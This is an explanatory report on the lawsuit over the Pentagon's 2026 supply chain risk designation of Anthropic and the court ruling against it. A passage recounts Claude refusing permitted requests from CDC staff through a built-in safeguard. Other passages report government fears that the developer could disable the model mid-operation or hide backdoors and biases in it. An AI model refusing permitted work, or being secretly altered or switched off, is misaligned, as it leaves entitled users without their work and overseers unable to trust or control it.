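# The court ruling that the Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic was "illegal and baseless"

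## What did the Pentagon do to Anthropic, and what did the judge decide?

*Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* is a lawsuit over the US government's treatment of Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. The parties and the court call the Department of Defense, or Pentagon, the "Department of War". In late February 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude without limits, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Within a week, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a legal label meant for adversaries who might sabotage military computer systems.

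On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the federal trial court in San Francisco ruled mostly in Anthropic's favor (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). She accepted that the Department may choose whatever AI supplier it likes, but held that the broad measures against Anthropic went far beyond such a choice and were "illegal and baseless". A month later, a divided appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation that Hegseth had made under a different statute, so the August ruling did not remove the label entirely.

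### Anthropic's work for the government

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Department of War started using Claude Gov, Anthropic's versions of the model for national security users, through partners' platforms. The Department's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months, then granted it a Top Secret facility clearance, which allowed the company to support classified projects. In June 2025 the Department and the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, cleared Claude for the highest security levels of unclassified cloud work. In July the Department's AI office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and in August the company announced a deal to supply all three branches of government.

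Anthropic's customers agree to a usage policy. The Department's version was looser than the public one and permitted offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. These two restrictions were only contract terms. Lin found in the August ruling that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Department used the model.

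The Department had therefore cleared and hired a company whose terms it would later call intolerable, and Lin counted that heavily against the government. James Harlow, the Justice Department lawyer who argued the case in July, thought this history helped his side. According to *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, Parloff's (2026) live account of the hearing, he replied that the Department had known Anthropic's public views on safety and worked with it anyway, so something other than those views must have changed its mind.

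### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

The dispute began in the fall of 2025 with a plan to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Department's platform for giving its staff access to AI models. The Department told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept a clause letting the Department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two. From December 4, 2025 until at least March 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, argued about the terms by email and exchanged draft contract language.

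Meanwhile, Hegseth made the demand general policy. In his AI strategy memorandum of January 9, he committed the department to adding "any lawful use" language to all its AI contracts within 180 days and to using models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" (Department of War, 2026).

In remarks reported by SecurityWeek, Michael said Anthropic had been willing to grant exceptions one at a time, but he refused them because he could not predict everything the military might want from AI over the next 20 years. An exchange in early December had already soured relations. Michael asked whether Anthropic would refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were flying toward the United States and Claude could stop them. According to Semafor's *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, people familiar with the administration's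 side said Amodei told him to check with Anthropic during the attack. People familiar with Anthropic's view disputed this and said the company had made an offer covering missile defense.

Michael also worried about the military's dependence on Claude, which until early 2026 was the only AI model authorized for classified settings. After the January raid in which US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, Anthropic asked Palantir, the data company through which the military ran Claude, whether the operation had used its model. Anthropic called the question routine, but Michael took it as a possible threat to the military's access. He warned Hegseth that the Department had no alternative if the software failed or refused a task in the next fight, according to *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026).

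Behind both worries was the Pentagon's position that it would not "let any company dictate the terms" of its operational decisions. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote this in a post quoted in *Pentagon's Anthropic Request Is Simple, Common-Sense* (Salcedo, 2026). Parnell also denied that the military wanted to do what Anthropic feared. In a statement carried by Fortune (2026), he wrote that it had "no interest" in using AI for the mass surveillance of Americans and that such surveillance was illegal.

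The day before the Department's final deadline, Michael explained in CBS News' *Pentagon official on Anthropic AI feud* why the Department would not put the two limits in the contract. He said that federal law and Pentagon policy already barred both uses, and that the Department would not promise a company in writing to give up means of defending the country. He had offered to acknowledge the existing laws and policies in the contract, and had invited Anthropic to join the military's AI ethics board. "At some level, you have to trust your military to do the right thing," he said. Anthropic replied that the new contract wording came with legal language that would let the Department set the safeguards aside at will.

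Amodei gave different reasons for the two restrictions. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that surveillance law had fallen behind the technology. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a picture of any person's life, automatically and for the whole population. A promise to obey the law would not rule out this practice. SecurityWeek reported Michael's complaint that Anthropic "didn't want us to bulk-collect public information on people", so the two sides had a real disagreement about surveillance.

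Anthropic and the Department were closer on weapons. Amodei did not object to autonomous weapons in principle, and wrote that they "may prove critical for our national defense". He thought current AI systems were too unreliable to select and attack targets without a human, and had offered to work with the Department on improving them. The Department's assurance on this point rested on its own policies, which, unlike a contract, it could change without Anthropic's agreement.

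Lin's case concerned what the government did after it failed to get what it wanted, and she did not decide which side was right in this argument.

### From the ultimatum to the designation

On February 24, Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, met Hegseth. The government did not contest Heck's account of the meeting, and Lin relied on it. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. He then gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Department, the Department's partners and every other agency, or he might use the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude without the restrictions. That law lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense requires.

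Amodei publicly refused on February 26, saying "we cannot in good conscience accede to their request." He offered to help the military move to another supplier if it wished to leave. He also pointed out that one of Hegseth's threats implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security, while the other implied that Claude was essential to it. The threats are more consistent than Amodei allowed if the concern is dependence, as it was for Michael, because relying on a supplier that nobody can replace is a risk. But the supply chain statute concerns sabotage, and Hegseth had said nothing at the meeting about Claude being unsafe, insecure or open to compromise.

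Two officials then took three separate actions, which differed greatly in scope, and Lin reviewed all three. News reports tend to describe them as a single ban. Axios' *Judge says government's case got "worse" in Anthropic fight* (2026), for example, refers to the Pentagon's decision "to blacklist Anthropic".

| Action | Date and form | What it ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Presidential Directive | February 27, Trump's post on Truth Social | Every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Department of War |
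| Hegseth Directive | February 27, Hegseth's post on X | The Department must designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and military contractors may do no business with Anthropic |
| Section 3252 designation | Determination of March 3, letter received on March 4 | Anthropic may not supply national security systems, as a contractor or a subcontractor |

Trump posted at 3:47 p.m., more than an hour before Hegseth's deadline ran out. His order covered agencies with no role in national security and did not mention supply chain risk. Hegseth posted a little over an hour later. His second order, the secondary boycott, went furthest because it barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even for non-military work. Several agencies cut off Claude the same day. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to Michigan Public's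 *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

The Pentagon prepared the paperwork afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page risk assessment, the Michael memo, dated Monday, March 2. Hegseth signed the formal determination the next day, and Anthropic received his letter on March 4. On March 5 the Department's chief information officer told its components to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems within 180 days.

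Only this third action named a statute as its basis, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 (section 3252), a defense procurement law that protects only national security systems. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) emphasized the letter's narrower scope, telling customers that it applied only to the use of Claude as a direct part of Department contracts and left most customers unaffected. That was true of the letter, but Hegseth's post, which announced a much wider ban, stayed up, and he had still not rescinded it when Lin ruled in August.

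Anthropic received two letters on March 4. In the second, Hegseth made a parallel designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, a 2018 procurement security law. Challenges to designations under that law must go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, so the dispute produced two lawsuits. The D.C. Circuit refused on April 8 to suspend the second designation while it considered the case, according to a law firm's summary, Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. That case was still pending on August 27.

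### The case in California

Anthropic sued in San Francisco on March 9, naming the Department of War, Hegseth and a long list of other agencies. It made five claims:

- The three actions punished the company for its speech, against the First Amendment.
- The government gave it no notice and no chance to respond, against the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process.
- The President had no power to issue his directive.
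- Hegseth's directive and the section 3252 designation violated the Administrative Procedure Act.
- The agencies that cut off Claude on the President's word violated a separate provision of the same act.

The Administrative Procedure Act is the general law under which US courts review federal agencies' decisions. A court can set a decision aside if the agency exceeded its legal authority or skipped a required procedure, or if the decision was "arbitrary and capricious", meaning that it lacked genuine, reasoned support. The challenger carries the burden of proof, and a judge may not overturn a decision just because she would have made a different one.

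The two sides also generally can't bring in new evidence about whether the decision was sound. The judge works from the administrative record, the set of documents that the agency certifies as the basis for what it did. Here the Department compiled that record and later added two sworn declarations that Michael had written for the lawsuit. This limit did not apply to the constitutional claims, so Lin could also weigh sworn statements from Anthropic and other outside material on those claims.

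Lin issued her first decision, a preliminary injunction, on March 26. This is a temporary order that preserves the status quo until the court reaches a final judgment. To get one, Anthropic had to show that it would probably win and would suffer irreparable harm in the meantime. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) barred the agencies from carrying out the Presidential Directive, and barred Hegseth and the Department from enforcing his directive or the section 3252 designation. Lin added that the Department did not have to use Claude and could move to other suppliers by lawful means.

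Lin delayed the injunction by seven days so that the government could ask a higher court for an emergency halt. The government appealed on April 2 but did not request a halt. Later that month, it asked the appeals court to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled in the related case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. The injunction therefore stayed in force until the August ruling. The three actions had operated unhindered for only about five weeks before it took effect.

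By the summer both sides wanted summary judgment, a final decision without a trial. A judge may grant it when the parties have no genuine dispute about any fact that matters and only legal questions remain. The judge must read the evidence in the way most favorable to the side that would lose. On the Administrative Procedure Act claims, the judge decides only whether the evidence in the record permitted the agency's decision.

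No witness testified at a trial, and no jury weighed the evidence. Lin often calls a fact "undisputed", by which she means that the other side put forward no evidence against it. Much of what she wrote about how Claude works comes from sworn statements by Anthropic's own executives, which the government had the chance to contradict but mostly did not. Uncontradicted statements are weaker proof than an independent technical examination, but they are enough for a court.

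Lin opened the July 30 hearing by telling the lawyers that the record "has gotten worse for the government" since March, Axios reported. She then said the government seemed to be claiming that it could treat any contractor that criticized it as an enemy, which she found "really troubling", according to Parloff's account. Harlow later argued that AI models are too large and opaque for the Department to inspect as it would a rifle, so it has to trust the company that trains them, and that Anthropic's conduct had destroyed that trust.

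Lin ruled four weeks later. Anthropic won on its First Amendment and due process claims, on its challenge to the Hegseth Directive and the section 3252 designation, and on its claim against nine agencies, including the Department of War, that had issued orders cutting off Claude. The government won on the claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers, because Anthropic had barely argued it. Five agencies that had taken only interim steps against Claude won just on the claim about those steps, while a few bodies that had taken no part won on every claim. Lin granted vacatur, which cancels the designation, and a permanent injunction, with the exact terms to follow in a separate order. She refused the government's request to put the injunction on hold for a week.

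## What does section 3252 allow the Secretary of War to do?

Section 3252 lets the Secretary of War keep a supplier out of the military's most sensitive computer systems when an adversary might use the supply chain to sabotage or spy on them. He can do this without a hearing, and sometimes without giving reasons. But the law applies only to purchases for those systems and gives him no authority over the rest of a contractor's business. Hegseth's formal designation of Anthropic was limited to such systems, but his post on X went far beyond them.

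### Why Congress passed the law

In December 2009 the Secretary of Defense reported to Congress that the globalization of the technology industry had left military networks more open to attack, because suppliers could introduce counterfeit or malicious code, or other defects, into systems the Pentagon depended on. The Senate Armed Services Committee agreed that the Secretary needed new powers to address this risk. The committee's report, which the contracting website Wifcon reprints in *Requirements for Information Relating to Supply Chain Risk*, focused on systems used for intelligence, for commanding forces or as part of a weapon.

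The committee's first draft would have given officials more power than the final law did. It left each exclusion to the "sole discretion" of the responsible official and ruled out any bid protest, the usual way for companies to challenge a purchasing decision. Officials would not have had to disclose which companies they had excluded, according to Nextgov's *Bill seeks to protect against counterfeit IT* (2010). The final version, section 806 of the defense authorization act for 2011, dropped the "sole discretion" wording. It required a written finding that milder measures would not work, and it ruled out bid protests only if the official also chose to limit disclosure of the reasons.

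Congress first granted the power for a three-year trial and later extended it to September 2018. In August 2018, Congress wrote it into permanent law, where it is now section 3252.

### What counts as a supply chain risk

The law defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary could "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a covered system, at any stage from design to maintenance, in order to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" it. The Pentagon recommended this definition, and the wording has barely changed since Congress adopted it.

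Congress did not define "adversary". In instructions issued in 2012, the Pentagon described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". "Other hostile elements" could include Americans, and nothing in the statute limits adversaries to foreigners. So Anthropic's nationality did not settle the case, although it mattered for the company's constitutional rights. The adversary also need not be the supplier. A foreign spy service could create a supply chain risk by tampering with an honest company's products.

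The acts on the list are all deliberate. When the Pentagon was writing its regulations, a commenter asked it to recognize that malicious threats were only one class of threat. The Pentagon replied that the statutory definition described "the only class of threat" to which the law applied (Department of Defense, *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement*, 2015). The law is therefore aimed at threats such as a router that secretly copies military traffic to a foreign government. If a router keeps failing because its maker tested it badly, it may be just as dangerous in battle, but the Pentagon has to deal with it in some other way.

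The third element, the covered system, limits the law's reach the most. A covered system is a national security system, meaning one that is used for intelligence, making or breaking codes, or commanding military forces or weapons, or that is critical to a military or intelligence mission. Systems that handle classified information also qualify. *Requirements for Information Relating to Supply Chain Risk*, part of the Pentagon's purchasing regulations (the DFARS), excludes routine business systems such as payroll, finance and logistics from the mission-critical category.

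The definition covers a "risk" that an adversary "may" act, so the Secretary doesn't have to wait for sabotage or prove that anyone attempted it. The parties in Lin's court argued over how much evidence he needs to find such a risk, and whether a supplier's open refusal of contract terms could support that finding.

### What the Secretary may do

The word "designate" appears nowhere in section 3252. The current text, *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk* in the United States Code, instead authorizes three actions during a purchase:

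- The Secretary can exclude a supplier that fails qualification standards meant to reduce supply chain risk.
- He can exclude one that scores unacceptably on supply chain risk when the Department compares bids.
- He can refuse to let a contractor hire a particular subcontractor, or order the contractor to leave that company out.

These powers cover the system itself and any "covered item of supply", meaning information technology that the Department buys to put into such a system and that could endanger the system if tampered with. An AI model built into a targeting system would likely qualify. Only the Secretary and the heads of the Army, Navy and Air Force hold these powers.

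Before excluding a supplier, the Secretary must consult procurement or other relevant officials in the Department. He must then find in writing that excluding the supplier is necessary to reduce the risk and protect national security, and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". Finally, he must notify the congressional committees, summarizing the risk assessment and explaining which less intrusive measures he considered and why he ruled them out.

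The Pentagon's regulations require more than the statute does. Two senior officials must jointly recommend the exclusion, based on a risk assessment by the Under Secretary of Defense for Intelligence. The statute also required these steps until December 2024, when Congress replaced them with the looser duty to consult. An agency has to follow its own regulations until it changes them, and this became a problem for the government in Lin's court.

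Companies had asked the Pentagon to exclude suppliers only as a last resort, and in 2015 it answered that it expected milder measures to reduce the risk enough in most cases. In a passage quoted by the law firm GW Thompson Law, it also said that each exclusion would apply to one purchase, "for a particular source selection and not a blanket exclusion", and that the company could compete again next time.

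Hegseth's designation of Anthropic doesn't look much like that. It was permanent and applied to every covered system at once. At the July hearing, Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, called it an unprecedented use of the power because it affected all covered systems, according to Parloff. The 2015 assurance would have given Anthropic a further argument, since the statute ties each of the three actions to "conducting a covered procurement". Lin did not rule on that point. She described the law as allowing the Secretary to exclude a designated company from covered systems in general, and struck the designation down for other reasons.

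### How this differs from ordinary debarment

The government usually bars untrustworthy contractors through suspension or debarment. Debarment generally shuts a company out of new federal contracts for a set period, and suspension does so temporarily, often during an investigation. The agency has to notify the company and give it a chance to respond, which in a debarment comes before the final decision.

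Section 3252 has no such procedure. Arnold & Porter's *Final DFARS Rule Heightens Importance of Supply Chain Risk Management for Contractors* (2015) warned that the Pentagon could exclude a company "without a hearing and potentially without an explanation". A subcontractor might never find out that it had been excluded, because the Pentagon could tell the main contractor to drop it without giving a reason, and the main contractor might not tell the subcontractor about the order.

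Lin thought the difference made sense because Congress was worried about foreign intelligence services and terrorists. They generally have no right to due process under the US Constitution and would be unlikely to turn up at a hearing. In the August ruling, she treated the written findings and the notice to Congress as a substitute for the company's chance to object. But an American company that does a lot of business with the federal government still has its constitutional rights, and Lin held that the government must respect them even when it follows section 3252.

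Section 3252 is also narrower than debarment. It covers only the Pentagon's purchases for sensitive systems, while a debarment normally applies across the federal government. But Covington's *Defense Increases Scrutiny of Supply Chain* (2016) warned that excluding a company several times in a row, with no chance to respond, "could effectively result in a blanket exclusion". That would have much the same effect as the Pentagon debarring the company, but without the procedural protections that come with debarment.

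The government told Lin that its ordinary purchasing powers would not cover Anthropic as a subcontractor. She was not persuaded, partly because this concern did not appear in the Michael memo. She also pointed out that the debarment rules already cover subcontracts. A contractor may not give a debarred company a subcontract worth more than $45,000 without a compelling reason, though the rule exempts off-the-shelf commercial products. That exemption might matter for a widely sold AI model, though perhaps less for the specialized Claude Gov.

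### Was this the first time?

Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) called Anthropic's designation "the first such designation ever applied to an American company". Contracting and national security specialists told Bloomberg Government much the same, according to *Anthropic at Risk of Huawei-Like Ban After Pentagon Punishment* (2026). Anthropic made a narrower claim in a statement quoted in Venable's *Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026), saying that the government had never before "publicly" applied the label to an American company.

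Anthropic's wording is safer because the law allows the Pentagon not to disclose exclusions. Arnold & Porter wrote in 2015 that use of the power had been "relatively rare to date", which suggests the Pentagon had already used it, although the firm named no case. Nobody outside the government can rule out that an American company was excluded.

Sources also disagree about whether the Pentagon had previously used section 3252 against foreign companies. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Anthropic Designated a "Supply Chain Risk"* (2026) says it had, against Russia's Kaspersky and China's Huawei. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, found only one publicly reported use of either supply chain statute before Anthropic. In September 2025, the Director of National Intelligence used the other statute to issue an order against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties. Lawfare's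 account is more specific and probably right. Congress restricted federal use of Kaspersky and Huawei products through separate laws, which may explain the confusion. If Lawfare is right, Anthropic was the first company, American or foreign, against which the Pentagon is publicly known to have used section 3252.

### Three users of Claude

Suppose three organizations were using Claude on the day of the designation. The first is a defense contractor building a system that includes Claude and that generals will use to direct troops. The second sews uniforms for the Army and uses Claude to keep its accounts. The third is the Treasury.

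Section 3252 applies to the first because command of military forces is a covered use and Claude would be part of the system the Department is buying. If the Secretary had met the law's conditions, he could have ordered the contractor to drop Anthropic as a subcontractor.

The government's lawyers told Lin in March that even here the designation applied only if Anthropic was a formal subcontractor on the project, according to Wiley Connect. On that reading, it did not stop the contractor's engineers from using Claude under a general license to write software for the command system. The Department would need some other authority to forbid that. The distinction is odd if the fear is hidden sabotage, since code that Claude writes could end up in the same command system.

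Section 3252 does not cover the uniform maker's use of Claude, even though the company is a military contractor. The company keeps its accounts for itself, not on the Department's behalf, and the Department is not buying Claude when it buys uniforms. The regulations also exclude equipment that a contractor acquires "incidental to a contract", so a company's office software does not fall under the law just because the company sells to the Army.

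Section 3252 does not apply to the Treasury because it governs defense purchases, and Hegseth does not run the Treasury. Civilian departments had no equivalent power when Congress created this one. According to a 2018 report by the U.S. House of Representatives, Homeland Security officials had complained that they lacked the authority to deal with such risks. Later that year, Congress passed the law behind Hegseth's parallel designation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent cited the President's direction when he announced on March 2 that his department was dropping Claude. Hegseth had not yet signed the section 3252 designation.

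The Department's March 5 order to remove Anthropic's products went beyond these limits. It included systems that are not covered systems and applied the ban to all contracts with defense companies. Like any customer, the Department may stop using a product on its own office computers, but it cannot use section 3252 to make the uniform maker stop using that product for its accounting.

### The secondary boycott

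Hegseth's February 27 post banned any business with Anthropic, so it would have applied to the uniform maker. Taken literally, the post would have required the company to give up either its accounting tool or its Army contract. A bank or cloud provider with military customers would have faced a similar choice if it sold services to Anthropic, even if it used no AI.

Before Lin could review the order under the Administrative Procedure Act, she had to decide whether a post on X was a "final agency action". Under the Supreme Court's test, the agency must have finished deciding, and its decision must have legal consequences. Courts apply the test pragmatically, and the form of the decision isn't decisive. Lin cited a case in which the appeals court in Washington had treated an Environmental Protection Agency press release as a binding rule because it barred companies from relying on certain studies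 that had tested pesticides on people.

Lin easily found that the first part was met. In the post, the head of the Department demanded immediate compliance and ended with "This decision is final." Lin also quoted the government's own brief against it. To support a different argument, the government had written that there was "no doubt about the Secretary's commitment to his course of action".

The legal consequences were harder to show, and the government's reply sounded reasonable. Everyone agreed that Hegseth had no power to forbid private companies to deal with each other, so the government asked Lin to assume that he had not meant what he plainly said. It could also point to its lawyers' statement to the court in March that contractors remained free to use Claude for work unrelated to the Department. Anthropic, too, had said publicly that a section 3252 designation could not extend to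 its customers' other business.

Lin rejected this for two reasons. If courts could not review an order because the official had no authority to give it, they could never stop the clearest cases of officials exceeding their powers. The Department also did not need a statute to make contractors obey, because it has wide freedom to choose whom it hires and could quietly stop giving contracts to companies that kept working with Anthropic. Lin named no contractor that had lost work this way, but she cited evidence that several law firms had alerted clients to the potentially far-reaching effects and suggested that military contractors might do best to reconsider their ties to Anthropic.

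The government's behavior makes the second reason convincing. In March its lawyer would not agree to an injunction against the boycott and said the Department "will take action as needed". Hegseth never withdrew the post. A contractor that got most of its income from the Pentagon would have taken a serious risk by relying on the government lawyer's account of what the Secretary had meant.

The government's only argument on this claim was that Lin could not review the order. It conceded that no statute authorized the boycott. According to Parloff, Harlow said at the July hearing that Hegseth had no legal authority beyond the purchasing actions listed in section 3252. Once Lin found that she could review the order, she ruled for Anthropic on this claim without having to weigh any evidence about national security.

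Lin was less sure about the other half of the post, in which Hegseth directed his Department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. Anthropic said this directive was already the decision and only the paperwork remained. The government said nothing had legal effect until the formal process ended in March. Lin called it a close question and did not decide it, because she found the designation unlawful either way.

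Harlow's last suggestion was that if Judge Lin wanted Hegseth to clarify whether the boycott existed, she could send the matter back to him and leave the post in force in the meantime. Lin refused because Hegseth had never had the authority to order a boycott.

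## What reasons did the Pentagon give for the designation?

The Pentagon said it feared that Anthropic would tamper with Claude, or switch it off, to stop the military from using it in ways the company opposed. Emil Michael, who had spent months negotiating with Anthropic, made this case in the four-page Michael memo. Two other senior officials attached the memo to a joint recommendation, and Hegseth signed the designation on their advice. He told Congress that the use of Anthropic's products "presents a significant supply chain risk", according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

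By the summer of 2026, with the case in court, the government no longer argued that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation. It argued mainly that the Department could not trust the company to build the next version honestly.

### The dangers Michael described

Part of Michael's case was that AI models in general are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation". A developer shapes a model's behavior through training, which produces an enormous set of numbers that nobody can read line by line as they could ordinary software.

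The most serious danger in the memo was interference during combat. In passages Judge Lin quoted in the August ruling, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during "ongoing warfighting operations, if it feels that its 'redlines' are crossed". The redlines were the two usage restrictions. If Claude stopped working while officers were using it to sort intelligence during a battle, they could lose information their troops depended on. Michael also thought Anthropic could secretly alter Claude before delivering it, which would require no access to military systems.

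He also raised the problem of "drift", writing that Claude could "degrade as new data is introduced" by Anthropic, which could happen without anyone intending it. The worry makes most sense when a new model replaces an old one, since a version trained on different data might fail at a task the old one handled well.

Michael concluded that the Department would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party", which might contain backdoors (concealed ways into a system) or hidden biases that would skew Claude's answers without its users noticing. He thought the technology was opaque enough for such changes to go undetected.

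In interviews after the designation, he was more specific about bias. He said on CNBC that Claude had "a different policy preference" built into it and would "pollute" the supply chain, according to Quartz's *Claude would 'pollute' the Pentagon's supply chain, a top official says*. On a podcast quoted by Semafor, he blamed Anthropic's culture, its staff and its "constitution", the document that sets out how the company wants Claude to behave. He did not want Lockheed Martin to design weapons with Claude, but he had no objection to Boeing using it for commercial jets. Hegseth's post, however, had barred military contractors from any business with Anthropic.

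A model could have this kind of bias without anyone at Anthropic intending to harm the military. For example, a model trained to be wary of violence might give a weapons engineer poor advice. But that is a complaint about how well the product suits the job, and the Department could address it by buying a different product.

Michael's claim about the contract was different because it required no technical interference. He wrote that by insisting on terms stricter than the law, Anthropic "seeks to grant itself an operational veto", and that this met the legal definition of a supply chain risk. The argument has some practical force because someone has to decide whether a particular mission counts as mass surveillance or lethal autonomous warfare, and a supplier with a contractual ban can claim a say in that decision. Hegseth had made a similar point at the February 24 meeting, saying that other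 suppliers "would never hold any veto power over" the Department. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the decision upholding the parallel designation, also opens with Anthropic's refusal to relax its contract limits.

Michael treated the company's public conduct as further evidence. He complained that Anthropic had "opted to publicly spat with DoW" and cited statements by Amodei and others. He seems to have reasoned that a supplier willing to turn public opinion against its customer during private talks might also use its technology against that customer.

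### How the risk grew, in Michael's account

The Department had used Claude under the same two restrictions since 2024, so Michael had to explain why they had become intolerable. He wrote that a "potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" had turned into "an unacceptable national security threat" in four stages:

1. Anthropic insisted on terms that would constrain the Department more than the law does.
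2. It demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain".
3. In the final weeks it used the talks for its own publicity and became "increasingly hostile" in the press, while the Department kept negotiating in good faith.
4. During active military operations, its leaders questioned a use of Claude that its contract with the Department's main contractor clearly allowed.

This account let the government explain why it had cleared and praised Anthropic before designating it a risk. In the government's view, the restrictions alone had been tolerable, but the company's later behavior changed what they meant. James Harlow, the government's lawyer, made the same argument at the July hearing, telling Lin that the whole was greater than the sum of its parts, according to Parloff. The argument still depends on the parts being true, and the government offered three incidents to support it.

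### The refusals at the CDC

Harlow said an incident in 2025 showed how the danger might arise. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, tried to use Claude for something they were allowed to do, but it refused some of their requests because of a built-in safeguard. The Department feared the same thing happening when the lives of soldiers and civilians were at stake.

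However, the CDC was using the commercial version of Claude, not Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. Lin found no sign in the record that the CDC suspected malice or even carelessness, or that it was unhappy with the solution.

The episode supports a modest version of the government's case, because it shows that a safeguard can block legitimate government work. It is much weaker evidence about sabotage, because the CDC could see the refusals when they happened and Anthropic helped remove them.

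### The question about an operation

The government gave more weight to a question that an unnamed Anthropic executive asked a company supplying the Department with operational software. In a declaration for the lawsuit, Michael said the executive had questioned whether it was proper to use Claude in a military operation. This was probably the exchange with Palantir after the January raid on Maduro, although the August ruling names neither the company nor the operation. If so, it came before the public quarrel in the final weeks, and Michael's four stages are out of order.

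Harlow said he would not give the wording of the question in open court because it concerned active operations. He told Lin that the question had also worried the contractor, and that no executive should ask how the military used the product. In his view, the question showed a "corporate moral judgment" that Anthropic might build into a future version of Claude. Lin asked whether the executive might simply have wondered if using Claude in that situation was a good idea. Harlow said that was not possible, based on the record.

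Lin disagreed in the August ruling. She found that the record did not show whether the executive was concerned about ethics, the law, Claude's abilities or something else. Michael identified no attempt to stop the operation or the use of Claude in it. Before the government took any measures, Amodei had also told the Department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

If a supplier questions something the contract allows, a customer might reasonably wonder what the supplier will do next. But the case for treating Anthropic's question as a warning sign depended on words that the government would not disclose in open court.

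### The alleged demand for real-time approval

Michael did not say in the memo when Anthropic had asked for an "approval role", but he did in his second declaration, on March 24. He said that at a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Department it would have to call them "in real time" to get permission for an exception to one of the redlines. This fits the press accounts of his question about hypersonic missiles and may describe the same conversation.

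Lin treated the remark as an offer to allow exceptions to the usage policy. She found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other control over operations. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the parallel case, denies that the company ever said it wanted an approval role.

Both sides could be describing the same words. Anthropic may have seen its offer to relax a rule on request as flexible, while an officer who had to phone a company during a missile attack would call that a veto. But the disagreement mattered only for missions near the two redlines, and Amodei had told the Department that he knew of no case in which the restrictions had obstructed an operation.

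### What else the file contained

The administrative record is more than 1,500 pages long, but much of it is other agencies' messages about dropping Claude. Fewer documents concern the designation itself, and several of those were written after Hegseth's decision.

| Document | Date | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Emails between Amodei and Michael | From December 2025 | Negotiations |
| Amodei's essay on AI risks, a New York Times interview with him, and news coverage of the dispute | January and February 2026 | Negotiations |
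| Due diligence report by an outside vendor | February 26 | Two days after Hegseth's ultimatum |
| Trump's and Hegseth's posts | February 27 | Hegseth orders the designation |
| Michael memo | March 2 | Next business day |
| Joint recommendation and Hegseth's determination | March 3 | Formal decision |
| News article on Amodei's leaked memo | March 4 | After the formal decision |
| Michael's two declarations | March 17 and 24 | Written for the lawsuit |

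Only one document supporting the designation, the vendor's 13-page report, predates Hegseth's post. Lin found no evidence in it of the risks the government later described. Anthropic wrote in its brief that it first received the determination, the recommendation and the memo on March 19, ten days after it sued.

Michael gave his most alarming account of the danger in his first declaration, where he called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would change Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. In a 40-page brief filed the same day, the government said that Anthropic's access to the military's "technical and operational warfighting infrastructure" would bring "unacceptable risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*.

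A week later, in his second declaration, Michael dropped the claim about a shutdown and discussed only the risk from model updates. Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, said at the July hearing that the government had changed its argument only after the company made clear that it had no control over Claude after delivery. The second declaration also mentioned an audit of the Department's existing Anthropic software for malicious or accidental intrusions. The government never claimed that the audit had found any wrongdoing.

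The Department added both declarations to the record to explain more fully its reasoning at the time. Courts sometimes allow this, but the declarations are weaker evidence of what persuaded Hegseth on March 3 than documents he could have read that day.

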